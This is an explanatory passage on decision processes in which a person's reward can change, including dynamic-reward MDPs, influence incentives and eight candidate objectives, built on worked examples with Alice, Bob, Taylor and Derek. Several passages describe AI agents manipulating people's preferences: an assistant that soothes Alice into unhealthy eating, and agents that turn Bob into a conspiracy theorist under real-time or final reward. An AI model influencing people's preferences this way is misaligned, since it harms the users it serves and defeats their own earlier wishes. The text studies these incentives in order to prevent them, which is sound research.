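# Decision processes in which human reward is a state the AI can change

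## What a standard decision process assumes about human reward

Sequential decision-making means choosing a series of actions when each action changes the situation for the next. The usual mathematical model for it is the Markov decision process (MDP). Researchers who want AI systems to act on human wishes mostly use this model. They represent a person's wishes as a reward function, a rule that scores every event, and build a system to maximize the total score. The reward function stays the same throughout the process.

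People's wishes change, and an AI system that talks with someone daily or chooses what they watch may be part of the reason. Newer models therefore let the person's reward change during the interaction, in some cases because of what the AI system does. Some of these models add the person's reward to the changing state of a Markov decision process (MDP), and some hide it from the system, which then has to infer it. Others represent causes and effects in a diagram, or treat the person as a second player who also adapts. Throughout, the *agent* is the AI system that acts, and the *person* is the human whose reward is at issue. Most of these models fix particular parts of the MDP, so this section describes the MDP first.

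### An MDP for ordering dinner

Suppose an assistant orders dinner every evening for a woman named Alice, who appears with a similar assistant in Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The *state* is whatever about the situation matters for the decision. Here it is Alice's health, which is either "well" or "sluggish". The *actions* are "salad" and "burger". A *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In this toy case the probabilities are all 0 or 1: a salad leaves Alice well the next evening and a burger leaves her sluggish. The *reward function* R(s, a) scores each dinner:

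| Alice's state | Salad | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 4 | 6 |
| Sluggish | 1 | 3 |

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *horizon* H is the number of steps that count. In the finite-horizon form that Carroll and colleagues use, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total

E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ],

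where the reward may also depend on the state that follows, a refinement that Alice's dinners do not need.

The best policy depends heavily on H. If only tonight counts and Alice is well, the burger is better, with a reward of 6 compared with 4 for the salad. Over two evenings, two burgers give 6 + 3 = 9, while a salad followed by a burger gives 4 + 6 = 10. Over any longer period, the best plan is salad every evening until the last and then a burger, because a burger on the last evening can't reduce any later reward.

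When the process has no natural end, the total can grow without limit, and modellers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away then counts γᵗ times its face value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this infinite-horizon version, which dominates both structural econometrics and reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error to maximise reward). The value V(s) of being in a state then satisfies Bellman's equation:

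V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

With γ = 0.9, an evening on which Alice is well is worth 40 (4 for a salad, plus 0.9 × 40), and an evening on which she is sluggish is worth 37. Ordering a burger when she is well is worth 6 + 0.9 × 37 = 39.3, so salad is better by 0.7. Compared with salad, the burger gains 2 tonight and loses 3 tomorrow, so salad is better whenever γ exceeds two thirds. A constant γ also keeps plans consistent over time, which other discounting rules do not guarantee.

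All of these calculations use the same table of rewards. Horizon and discounting determine how much the future counts, but they don't affect what Alice likes, and nothing in the model allows her preferences to change.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An assistant would rarely know for certain whether Alice is well. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, covers this case by adding observations, together with the probability of each observation in each state. Say the agent can see only whether Alice went for a walk, and that she walks on 80% of the days when she is well and on 20% of the days when she is sluggish. Starting from even odds, a walk raises the probability that she is well to

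(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The agent chooses actions using this probability distribution instead of the state itself. For instance, tonight's expected reward for a burger is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. After the order, the agent uses the transition function to predict tomorrow's distribution, then corrects the prediction with tomorrow's observation. In many POMDPs, the agent also benefits from acting to gain information, since a question that brings no reward tonight can improve a month of later decisions.

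Designers can also put the person's reward in the hidden part. The agent might begin with two candidate tables, one for an Alice who prefers burgers and one for an Alice who prefers salads, and keep a probability distribution, called a posterior, over which table is right. This accounts for the agent's uncertainty about Alice, but not for changes in her preferences if the hidden label keeps one value for the whole run. In that case, the agent treats an order from January and an order from June as evidence about the same unchanging fact.

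### Learning the reward from choices

Someone has to supply a decision process with its table of rewards. In chess, a programmer can write it down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. No such table exists for scrambling an egg, an example Rawat and Rust take from earlier work on learning from human preferences, let alone for looking after someone's diet. *Reward learning* instead infers a reward function from a person's choices, ratings, corrections or demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations, dates from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. It works at very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences in Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the overall quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

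To get from choices back to rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The common one is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, also known as the softmax or logit model:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(β · Q(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Alice is well, orders for herself and thinks only of tonight, so that her values are 6 for the burger and 4 for the salad. With β = 1 she orders the burger with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88. With β = 0 she is equally likely to order either, and as β grows she hardly ever orders the salad. Economists derived the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses the best option, and that the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything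 the person takes into account.

Reward learning uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. If Alice orders the burger 88 times in 100, the logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so with β = 1 the burger must be worth about 2 more than the salad. The absolute rewards remain unknown, because adding 10 to both would not change her choices. The gap is also unknown unless β is known, because a gap of 4 with β = 0.5 produces the same order frequencies. Many reward functions therefore fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the foundational problems of both fields.

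How far ahead the person looks matters just as much. If Alice plans with γ = 0.9, her values are 40 for the salad and 39.3 for the burger, and with β = 1 she orders salad about two times in three. An analyst who assumes those orders reflect only how much she enjoys tonight's dinner will conclude that she enjoys salad more by 0.7, when in fact she enjoys the burger more by 2.

Mistakes of this kind are common because most methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues collect several examples, including a learner that watches a weak chess player and infers that the player wants to lose. They argue that the output of reward learning reflects a person's whole frame of mind at the time, including beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences. They therefore define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would return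 if applied to that person now. Few people would expect it to return the same reward function for the same person 80 years later.

### What one reward function leaves out

A standard decision process assumes that the reward function R stays the same over time. This assumption is harmless for chess or a ten-minute task, but doubtful over months. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that hunger and scarcity shift what people want, that people come to value an option more after choosing it (mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand), and that the wording of a question can alter the preference it was meant to measure. The last finding is a particular problem for reward learning, because a system that asks people for ratings may change the preferences it is trying to learn.

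A fixed reward function handles changes in a person's preferences badly. Suppose Alice rates burgers at +6 fifty times in spring, then talks to her doctor and rates them at −6 fifty times in autumn. The single number that best fits all hundred ratings is 0, which would mean that Alice is indifferent to burgers, though she wasn't in either season.

The agent may also cause the change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction over time. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes them and ends up supporting a routine of unhealthy meals that Alice is sincerely content with. The training signal doesn't distinguish this outcome from one in which she had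 always liked fast food and never worried, because both produce high ratings. If an MDP has no variable for Alice's outlook, its designers can't represent the difference, so they can't penalise it either.

It is also unclear which judgement should count, because the Alice who made the original request might be horrified by a result that the later Alice endorses. Combining one person's wishes at different times is much like combining the wishes of different people, which voting theory studies, except that here the agent can change the wishes it is combining. More data would not settle the question, because an agent that knew exactly how Alice would score every dinner at every point in her life would still need a rule for deciding which scores to add up.

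### Stable tastes in economics

Economists met the same difficulty long before AI researchers did, and for much of the twentieth century they usually responded by holding tastes fixed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defended this approach, proposing that "one may usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people". They argued that even apparent changes in taste could be explained without a change in the utility function. In their account, people who hear more good music tend to want more of it because listening builds skill. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour, and people consume more appreciation when it takes less time to produce. With heroin, each use reduces the capacity for later euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. A user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to this will take more and more heroin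 while getting less and less euphoria.

In MDP terms, musical skill is a state variable and R is fixed. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis cannot be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its results. That seems a fair test for predicting demand. But they also draw conclusions about welfare, which depend much more heavily on the assumption that R is fixed. For example, they conclude that someone who takes heroin while accurately foreseeing the harm is better off than if others had prevented it. This follows if one utility function covers the person's whole life, but if the drug also changes what the person cares about, it doesn't follow until we specify which preferences to judge by.

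A few economists had addressed that problem directly. Harsanyi (1953), in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, was the first to treat it in any depth, as far as Carroll and colleagues know. He based welfare on what people say they prefer, and he had to assume that we can compare a person's judgements of utility before and after their tastes change. Von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, considered only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalled proving that some welfare economics remains possible in that case. Many theorists doubted that the result would extend to more goods, and nobody in economic theory followed it up. He described the underlying problem as a measuring rod that changes along with the system it measures.

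His later paper extends the result to any number of goods. It counts a moment as an improvement if, by the person's tastes at that moment, the present is at least as good as the immediate past. If every new situation makes the old one look more attractive, a person can approve of each change and still end up where they started. A recommender system that counts approval at each step would record steady progress around this loop. Von Weizsäcker rules out such loops by assumption and shows that the remaining preferences are "adaptive", meaning they lean towards whatever the person is already used to. With some further conditions, he can then rank all bundles of goods by whether a path of improvements leads from one to another. So welfare can still be compared when tastes change, but only if they change in a particular way.

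AI research took the assumption that reward is fixed mainly from the MDP. Rawat and Rust describe how econometricians and machine-learning researchers, who started independently, both adopted the decision model that Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard had developed by 1960, and both tried to estimate a single reward function r(s, a). Kanwal and Tran find that most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, still treats human preferences as fixed targets.

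### Letting the reward vary

Dropping the convention requires one new variable. Let θ, the *reward parameter*, stand for whatever determines how the person evaluates events at a given time, and let R_θ be the corresponding reward function. A modeller who lets θ vary must first specify what changes it. Alice's tastes may drift with age whatever the assistant does, or they may shift because of what it orders and says. A dynamic-reward MDP can represent both by letting θ evolve together with the state of the world. Who observes θ also matters. An agent that has to infer θ from Alice's orders faces a harder task than one that can observe it directly, and Alice may not know it well herself. When her evaluations at different times conflict, the objective has to specify which evaluations count, because the transition probabilities do not determine this. Alice may also be planning. If she knows that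 the assistant learns from her orders, she may choose a salad tonight to change what it offers her next month, and an agent that treats the order as a plain report of her tastes will misread it.

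## How a dynamic-reward MDP is built

The dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the changing reward parameter θ to an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues define it as a tuple M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where

- S is the set of world states s;
- Θ is the set of reward parameters θ that the person can have;
- A is the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the agent does;
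- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

An MDP is the special case in which Θ has a single member.

The transition function T covers the world and the person jointly, so each can affect the other. A change in θ is passive if the probability of each θ′ is the same for every action, and active if that probability depends on the action. θ can also affect the world. For example, if Alice worries about her health, she may take more walks, which changes the next world state.

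The family R_θ contains one reward function for each reward parameter θ. Each function takes a world state, an action and the next world state as inputs. The person's current θ is not an input, so every R_θ can score every step, including steps where the person holds a different θ. For example, a worried Alice can score a burger that a future, unworried Alice will enjoy. Carroll and colleagues consider such judgements important because someone who is not being manipulated may object strongly to a future in which they are happily manipulated. A DR-MDP gives each step a score for every reward parameter, instead of the single score an MDP gives. The trajectory objective U(ξ), which scores a whole history of states, reward parameters and actions, determines which of these scores to add up.

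### The Bob example

The main example in the paper has a person called Bob and an AI system that can expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. There is only one world state, so all the movement is in θ. Bob starts out "natural" and can become "influenced". The agent's action alone determines what he is at the next step, whatever he was before:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
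| Score from natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Score from influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |
| Bob at the next step | natural | influenced |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even when he would believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even when he would no longer believe them.

Suppose the agent chooses "influence" twice in a row. Bob is natural at the first step and influenced at the second. A log of ratings collected as events happen would contain −100 and then +100, as if Bob had come to like something he first disliked. The DR-MDP has four scores for the same two steps. Natural Bob scores both steps −100 and influenced Bob scores both +100, so neither version's scores change between steps.

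Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as plausible results of asking Bob, in each condition, to value each possible event. One objection is that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, natural Bob's −100 should be larger in magnitude the longer he would remain one. They answer that this lets natural Bob set his score in response to influenced Bob's. If influenced Bob may do the same, each will keep increasing the size of his score to outweigh the other's, without end. The exchange is a reason to be wary of adding one Bob's scores to the other's, since their sizes may not be comparable.

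### What the reward parameter contains

Carroll and colleagues also call θ the person's *cognitive state*, because it covers everything inside the person that affects their evaluations. They define R_θ operationally as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would return for a person in that state.

This definition doesn't require anyone to find the person's "true" reward function. Carroll and colleagues see two ways of finding one, and neither looks practical. Researchers could correct people's feedback for every bias, but earlier work has shown that learning those biases from behaviour is impossible in general. Or they could put the person in a condition where the feedback needs no correcting, like that of the ideal observer the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, who had to be omniscient. The operational definition needs only a person and a method.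 It also fits several views of what AI systems should aim at. The tuple is the same whether the method is inverse reinforcement learning, which yields the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, or one that corrects for some biases, which yields something nearer to informed preferences.

A drawback is that many things count as a change of reward that few people would describe that way. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want the assistant to serve breakfast, so a method that can't detect a full stomach will return a different reward function from the one it returned an hour earlier. Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether this should count, and they think it strange to call a changed belief about the world a changed reward. The DR-MDP does not settle the question. If a method can separate hunger from preference, the modeller can move hunger into the world state,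 but anything the method can't separate stays in θ.

Kanwal and Tran make more of these distinctions in advance. Their model has separate variables for the person's preferences, the person's beliefs and the *interaction structure*, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set the interaction structure, while the learned policy picks the actions. In principle an investigator could then ask whether Bob changed because of the videos an algorithm chose or because of how the app displayed them, but preferences and beliefs are both hidden, and someone has to infer them from the same behaviour, feedback and language. Carroll and colleagues add that separating out beliefs would still leave designers with value judgements to make, because they would have to choose an objective under which the agent cannot gain by making the person's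 beliefs worse.

Another drawback of tying the reward function to a method is that the function then depends on how people's answers fit the method's assumptions. Methods that learn from comparisons have to assume something about how people compare two stretches of behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines three such assumptions. People might prefer the stretch that collects more reward, the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour, or the one that does more to improve the expected total. The paper studies how to influence people so that their stated preferences fit the assumption. Its notation separates a ground-truth reward function r from the learned approximation r̂, so teaching people to answer differently can improve the estimate of r without changing r. Under the operational definition there is no separate r, so the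 same teaching changes the person's reward function. For a similar reason, anyone comparing a person's reward function across two years has to use the same method both times, or a software upgrade will look like a change in the person.

This definition of θ works for predicting what an AI system will do, because developers train the system on the output of a reward-learning method, including its mistakes. It is a poor guide to whether the system has harmed someone, because θ can change in the same way when a person's values change, when they have just eaten, or when a questionnaire is reworded.

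### When no policy suits every θ

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises

E_π [ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ].

The evaluation uses the same θ at every step, even when the person's θ changes. Under natural Bob's θ, doing nothing throughout gives a reward of 10 per step, and each use of "influence" lowers the total by 110. Under influenced Bob's θ, constant influence gives 100 per step, and each step without it lowers the total by 200.

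A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policies for natural Bob never influence him, while the best policies for influenced Bob always do. A reward function can change without creating ambiguity. If influenced Bob rated doing nothing +100 and influence −100, his reward function would still differ from natural Bob's, but doing nothing would be best for both.

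A case can be normatively ambiguous even when a person's possible selves agree about some outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI system can encourage one career or the other or leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor would be equally content with either career. Taylor the cook would rather have been encouraged to cook, and Taylor the teacher to teach. All three agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, but the case is still ambiguous because no policy is best for all three.

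Testing for ambiguity only requires comparing policies under one θ at a time, so multiplying all of natural Bob's scores by a thousand would not change the result. The definition therefore does not need Harsanyi's assumption that judgements before and after a change of taste are comparable.

### Influence and the incentive to influence

To say that an agent influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. As a baseline, Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which takes a "do nothing" action at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequence (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) under that policy, and any policy that produces a different distribution *influences the reward*. If no available policy does, the reward is *uninfluenceable*, though it may still change on its own.

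Left alone, Bob stays natural with probability 1. Several kinds of behaviour therefore count as influence:

- An agent that influences Bob once and then leaves him alone has influenced the reward, even though he ends up as he began.
- So has an agent that influences him with a probability of only 1% at each step, because the definition does not measure size.
- If Bob starts out influenced, doing nothing returns him to natural at the next step. An agent that keeps him supplied with conspiracy theories leaves him exactly as it found him, and this counts as influence too, because it prevents a change.

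The formal definition has a small gap. The sequence stops at θ_{H−1}, but the last action affects θ_H, so the definition doesn't count influence at the final step and excludes all influence in a one-step process. Carroll and colleagues do discuss influence over a single step, and adding θ_H to the sequence would make the definition cover it.

Kanwal and Tran measure the size of the influence at each step as the distance between the average θ under the agent's policy and the average θ under a baseline policy. They then cap both the distance at any one step and the total over time. If natural Bob is coded as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, an agent that influences him 1% of the time is at a distance of 0.01 from inaction, and one that always influences him is at a distance of 1. This measure misses changes that leave the average the same. If a baseline leaves everyone at 0.5 on some political scale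 and a recommender moves half of them to 0 and half to 1, the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would cover this case, because it compares whole distributions.

An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every optimal policy under it influences the reward. Adding up influenced Bob's scores creates this incentive, because the only way to do best is to influence him at every step, but adding up natural Bob's scores does not. If two policies tie for best and only one influences Bob, there is no incentive by this definition, though training could still produce the policy that influences him.

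The definition is broad in another respect, because it includes influence that is only a side effect. If developers reward an agent purely for acting as randomly as possible, it will choose between its two actions with equal probability and influence Bob about half the time. This counts as an incentive for influence, even though the objective doesn't depend on Bob's opinions. The instrumental control incentive, a narrower notion from the study of influence diagrams, excludes such side effects. Carroll and colleagues include them because they can be harmful.

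### What "do nothing" means in practice

In Bob's case, the specification includes the inaction policy. A real recommender has no obvious inaction policy, because it has to show something and an empty screen would itself be a drastic intervention. Carroll and colleagues face this problem in one of their examples, where a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. They treat showing news as the "do nothing" action because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

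A chatbot can stay silent, but someone who gets no answer to a health question will ask a friend or a search engine, so the natural reward evolution depends on which they turn to. The inaction policy also does nothing at *every* step, so by the fiftieth message, the baseline is a world in which the conversation never took place.

People who study social media have had to use substitutes. According to Carroll and colleagues, the most common is probably a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Others are a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran describe a no-platform study in which researchers randomly assigned people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study measured the effect of Facebook as a whole,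 including friends' posts, and didn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm.

The choice of substitute can change whether a recommender counts as influencing Bob. Suppose several of his friends post conspiracy theories. A chronological feed would show him their posts and might well turn him into a believer, while a random sample of everything on the platform would contain few such posts and leave him natural. A recommender that keeps him natural by hiding his friends' posts therefore counts as influencing him if the substitute is the chronological feed, but not if it is the random sample.

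In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a random feed as their baseline. Their ideal baseline was a user who could access and take in all existing content, rather than a recommender's small and biased selection, but nobody can collect data from such a user. A random feed at least removes the recommender's control, and they call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". In their simulation, these shifts were not small, and they ran in the opposite direction from the shifts caused by recommenders trained for engagement.

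They then scored the choices of each recommender's simulated users in two ways, by the preferences the users held at the time and by those they would have held on a random feed. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the first standard and −1.09 by the second. One that looked only one step ahead scored 5.71 and 2.01. So the ranking of the two systems depends on which θ is used to score them. The researchers also tried the users' initial preferences as a baseline, but called this very crude, since a system that optimised for it would try to stop people from changing at all.

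Even a well-defined baseline may be a poor standard of conduct. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system may be better compared with a human tutor, because leaving a student untaught is not a good standard. They also point out that comparison with no intervention works badly when the person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. If Bob were already becoming a conspiracy theorist, an agent that talked him out of it would count as influencing him. Carroll and colleagues would accept this, since they don't regard influence as bad in itself and note that it may be the purpose of a therapy chatbot.

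They defend the inaction policy as still useful for theory, and argue that designers who struggle to say what inaction would be should be all the more careful about influence. This is reasonable advice, but the operator of a real feed still can't say definitely whether it influences people until someone has chosen a baseline and defended it.

### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the modeller knows every reward function and all the transition probabilities. Their optimal policies can also depend on the current θ, so the agent in effect observes Bob's state of mind directly. A real system would have to estimate all of this from data. These assumptions do not weaken their main argument, because even with perfect information the modeller would still have to decide whose scores count. But anyone who wants to use a DR-MDP to check a product before release would need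 those estimates.

The formalism also restricts Θ to reachable reward parameters, those that some policy has a nonzero probability of producing. This excludes a perfectly informed and impartial Bob, whose opinion many people would want to hear, but includes any Bob that some policy could produce, however objectionable the means. A more persuasive agent can produce more versions of Bob, and a policy has to satisfy all of them. A case with a clear answer for a weak agent may therefore become ambiguous for a strong one, even if the strong agent never uses its extra powers.

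All the actions in the tuple belong to the agent. Bob can close the app, complain or click on something he dislikes to confuse the algorithm only if that behaviour is already built into T. This formulation works if he reacts to events in a stable way, but not if he works out what the agent is doing and changes his behaviour in response. It also obscures the question of who is in control. Carroll and colleagues remark that an AI assistant, unlike a person trying to keep a resolution, can credibly commit to a plan, "assuming the person cannot switch it off".

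No reward function in the model can score a change of θ directly, because R_θ(s, a, s′) does not take the new θ′ as an input. Natural Bob can give −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, but he cannot separately penalize becoming someone who believes them. If the "influence" action worked only half the time, his score would be −100 whether or not it worked, because the world state is the same in both cases. One remedy is to include enough information in the world state to reveal θ, such as which forums Bob has joined. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that reward functions can evaluate changes from one reward function to another, which would let people express *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how their own preferences change.

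Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits on which policies the agent may use. One is the cap on influence described above. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, as they are at the end, not much regret what happened. A policy that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist would easily meet this requirement, so only the other limits could rule it out.

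## Why adding the preference to the state does not choose an objective

A modeller could try to simplify the DR-MDP by putting θ in the state, like any other changing fact that affects the reward, and going back to a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues consider this proposal in detail. The result is a *factored MDP*, an ordinary MDP whose state consists of several variables. Here the state is the pair (s, θ), and the reward function has the form R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}).

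Someone still has to fill in the values of R. The person may have one θ at the start of a step and another at the end, and the two can disagree about the step. The usual choice is the score the person gives at the start:

R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) = R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

An agent that maximises total reward then maximises the sum of the person's evaluations at each moment. Bob's table contains the same four numbers as in the DR-MDP, but each now applies only while Bob is in the matching condition. Natural Bob's −100 counts when the agent shows him his first conspiracy theory, but not when it shows influenced Bob his hundredth, although natural Bob would object to that one too. The modeller has decided whose opinion counts at each step, perhaps without noticing the choice.

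A more careful modeller could reasonably leave R unspecified until someone has argued for a way to define it. The modeller would then face the same question as in the DR-MDP, but with less convenient notation, because the factored MDP has no separate symbol for what natural Bob thinks of a step that happens while he is influenced.

### Turning any objective into an MDP

The objection does contain some truth, because once designers have chosen a trajectory objective U(ξ), they can always find an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Carroll and colleagues prove this by putting the whole history in the state. For a DR-MDP with horizon H, the construction goes as follows:

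1. The state at time t is the complete record so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t).
2. The actions stay the same. After action a_t, the process adds a_t, s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1} to the record, with the probability that the DR-MDP gives to that s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1}.
3. Every reward is 0 until the last step, which pays U(ξ) for the completed record ξ.

This is an MDP because the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Any policy that chooses actions based on the record produces each complete history with the same probability in both processes, because the transition probabilities are the same. Each history also earns the same total in both, since the new MDP gives zero reward until the final step, when it gives U(ξ). The policy's expected total in the new MDP is therefore E_π[U(ξ)], which is its expected score in the DR-MDP. The two processes rank all policies identically, so they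 have the same best policies.

Keeping the whole record in the state makes the state space very large. With two actions, Bob's agent can produce more than a billion different records in 30 steps. Many objectives need much less memory. For the sum of moment-by-moment evaluations, the pair (s, θ) is enough, as Carroll and colleagues point out. If every step is scored using the person's initial θ, the state also has to include θ₀. If every step is scored using the final θ, the agent can keep one running total for each possible θ and collect the total for θ_H at the end. Carroll and colleagues leave to future work a general account of which objectives allow such shortcuts.

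Computing the moment-by-moment sum requires only θ. This convenience may be why the sum looks like the natural objective for a factored MDP, but it doesn't show that the sum is the right way to judge a step. The theorem doesn't show this either, because U(ξ) is an input to step 3 of the construction. Designers who start with a different U(ξ) get an MDP with the same states, actions and transitions but a different final reward.

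### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most have a rough counterpart in existing practice or theory:

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t R_{θ_t}: the person at each step scores that step | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement |
| Final reward | Σ_t R_{θ_H}: the person at the end scores every step | Training on people's judgements of finished behaviour |
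| Initial reward | Σ_t R_{θ₀}: the person at the start scores every step | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) · R_θ | Scoring by the preferences people would have had without the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t R_{θ_t}, using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | New proposal |
| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t} for the current step only | Most recommenders now in use |
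| Privileged reward | Σ_t R_{θ*}, for one θ* that the designers choose | Correcting feedback for biases; ideal observers |
| ParetoUD | No sum: any policy that every θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy beats for one θ without a loss for another | New proposal |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD restrict which policies the agent may use, either in addition to scoring single histories or instead of it. The reduction theorem as stated doesn't cover those restrictions.

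The counterparts depend on simplifying assumptions, including what counts as a step. Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers. If each word fragment is a step, this training resembles final reward, because the reader judges the answer after reading all of it. If each reply is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because it doesn't account for later replies.

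### Three steps with Bob

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the agent acts three times. If it always influences him, he is natural at the first step and influenced from then on. If it never does, he stays natural.

| Whose scores count | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment (real-time) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob at the start (initial) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
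| Bob at the end (final) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

None of the six other three-action sequences beats the better of these two under any of the three rules. The agent therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist under real-time and final reward, and leaves him alone under initial reward. The transition probabilities and Bob's four scores are the same under all three rules.

Under real-time reward, the result also depends on the horizon. Constant influence earns 100H − 200 over H steps and inaction earns 10H, so influence earns less over two steps (0 versus 20) and more over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of deterministic processes in which θ can change once and can't change back. If a higher average reward is possible after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough, because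 the gain grows with the horizon and the reward lost in causing the change doesn't. Under final reward, influence earns more even over a single step, since influencing Bob earns 100 as judged by the Bob who results, while leaving him alone earns 10.

If Bob starts in his natural state, a myopic agent leaves him alone, because that earns 10 and influencing him earns −100. But if Bob starts out influenced, the myopic agent keeps him that way for a reward of 100 per step, and so does an agent that uses initial reward. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A short horizon can also create bad incentives. For example, a recommender that counts only the next click may choose clickbait and ignore the loss of trust that follows.

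Natural shifts reward gives the same totals as initial reward here, because Bob's preferences stay natural when the agent leaves him alone. Constrained real-time reward also leads to inaction. The result under privileged reward depends entirely on which version of Bob's preferences the designers choose.

ParetoUD permits only inaction. Let k be the expected number of times a policy influences Bob over the three steps. Natural Bob rates the policy at 30 − 110k, and influenced Bob rates it at −300 + 200k. Inaction has k = 0, so natural Bob rates every other policy below it. That is enough to rule those policies out under ParetoUD, however much influenced Bob would gain from them.

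The rule's result depends on the baseline, so the rule is less impartial between the two Bobs than it looks. If the designers compared policies with constant influence instead of inaction, influenced Bob would veto every other policy, and only constant influence would pass. Inaction is easier to defend as a baseline because it represents the world without the system, but that argument is about legitimacy and cannot be derived from the two Bobs' scores.

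Philosophers have debated similar tests for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person might also say this, and requires approval before the nudge as well. ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions and to every θ that the agent could produce. In Taylor's case, it lets the agent encourage either career, since all three versions of Taylor prefer both to staying stuck. But Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often recommend inaction in practice, and Bob's case shows that a small disagreement is enough to cause this.

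### How judging by the initial θ can still change it

An agent can have a reason to change θ even if it scores everything by the person's initial θ. Carroll and colleagues show this with the "writer's curse", an example adapted from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

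Under initial reward, the best policy is to make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. This outcome scores highly under his initial θ, but becoming a poet changes his θ. He would then rate his life at −10 per step, but those ratings don't count. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone. Under real-time reward, which led to such a bad result for Bob, the best policy is to leave Derek alone.

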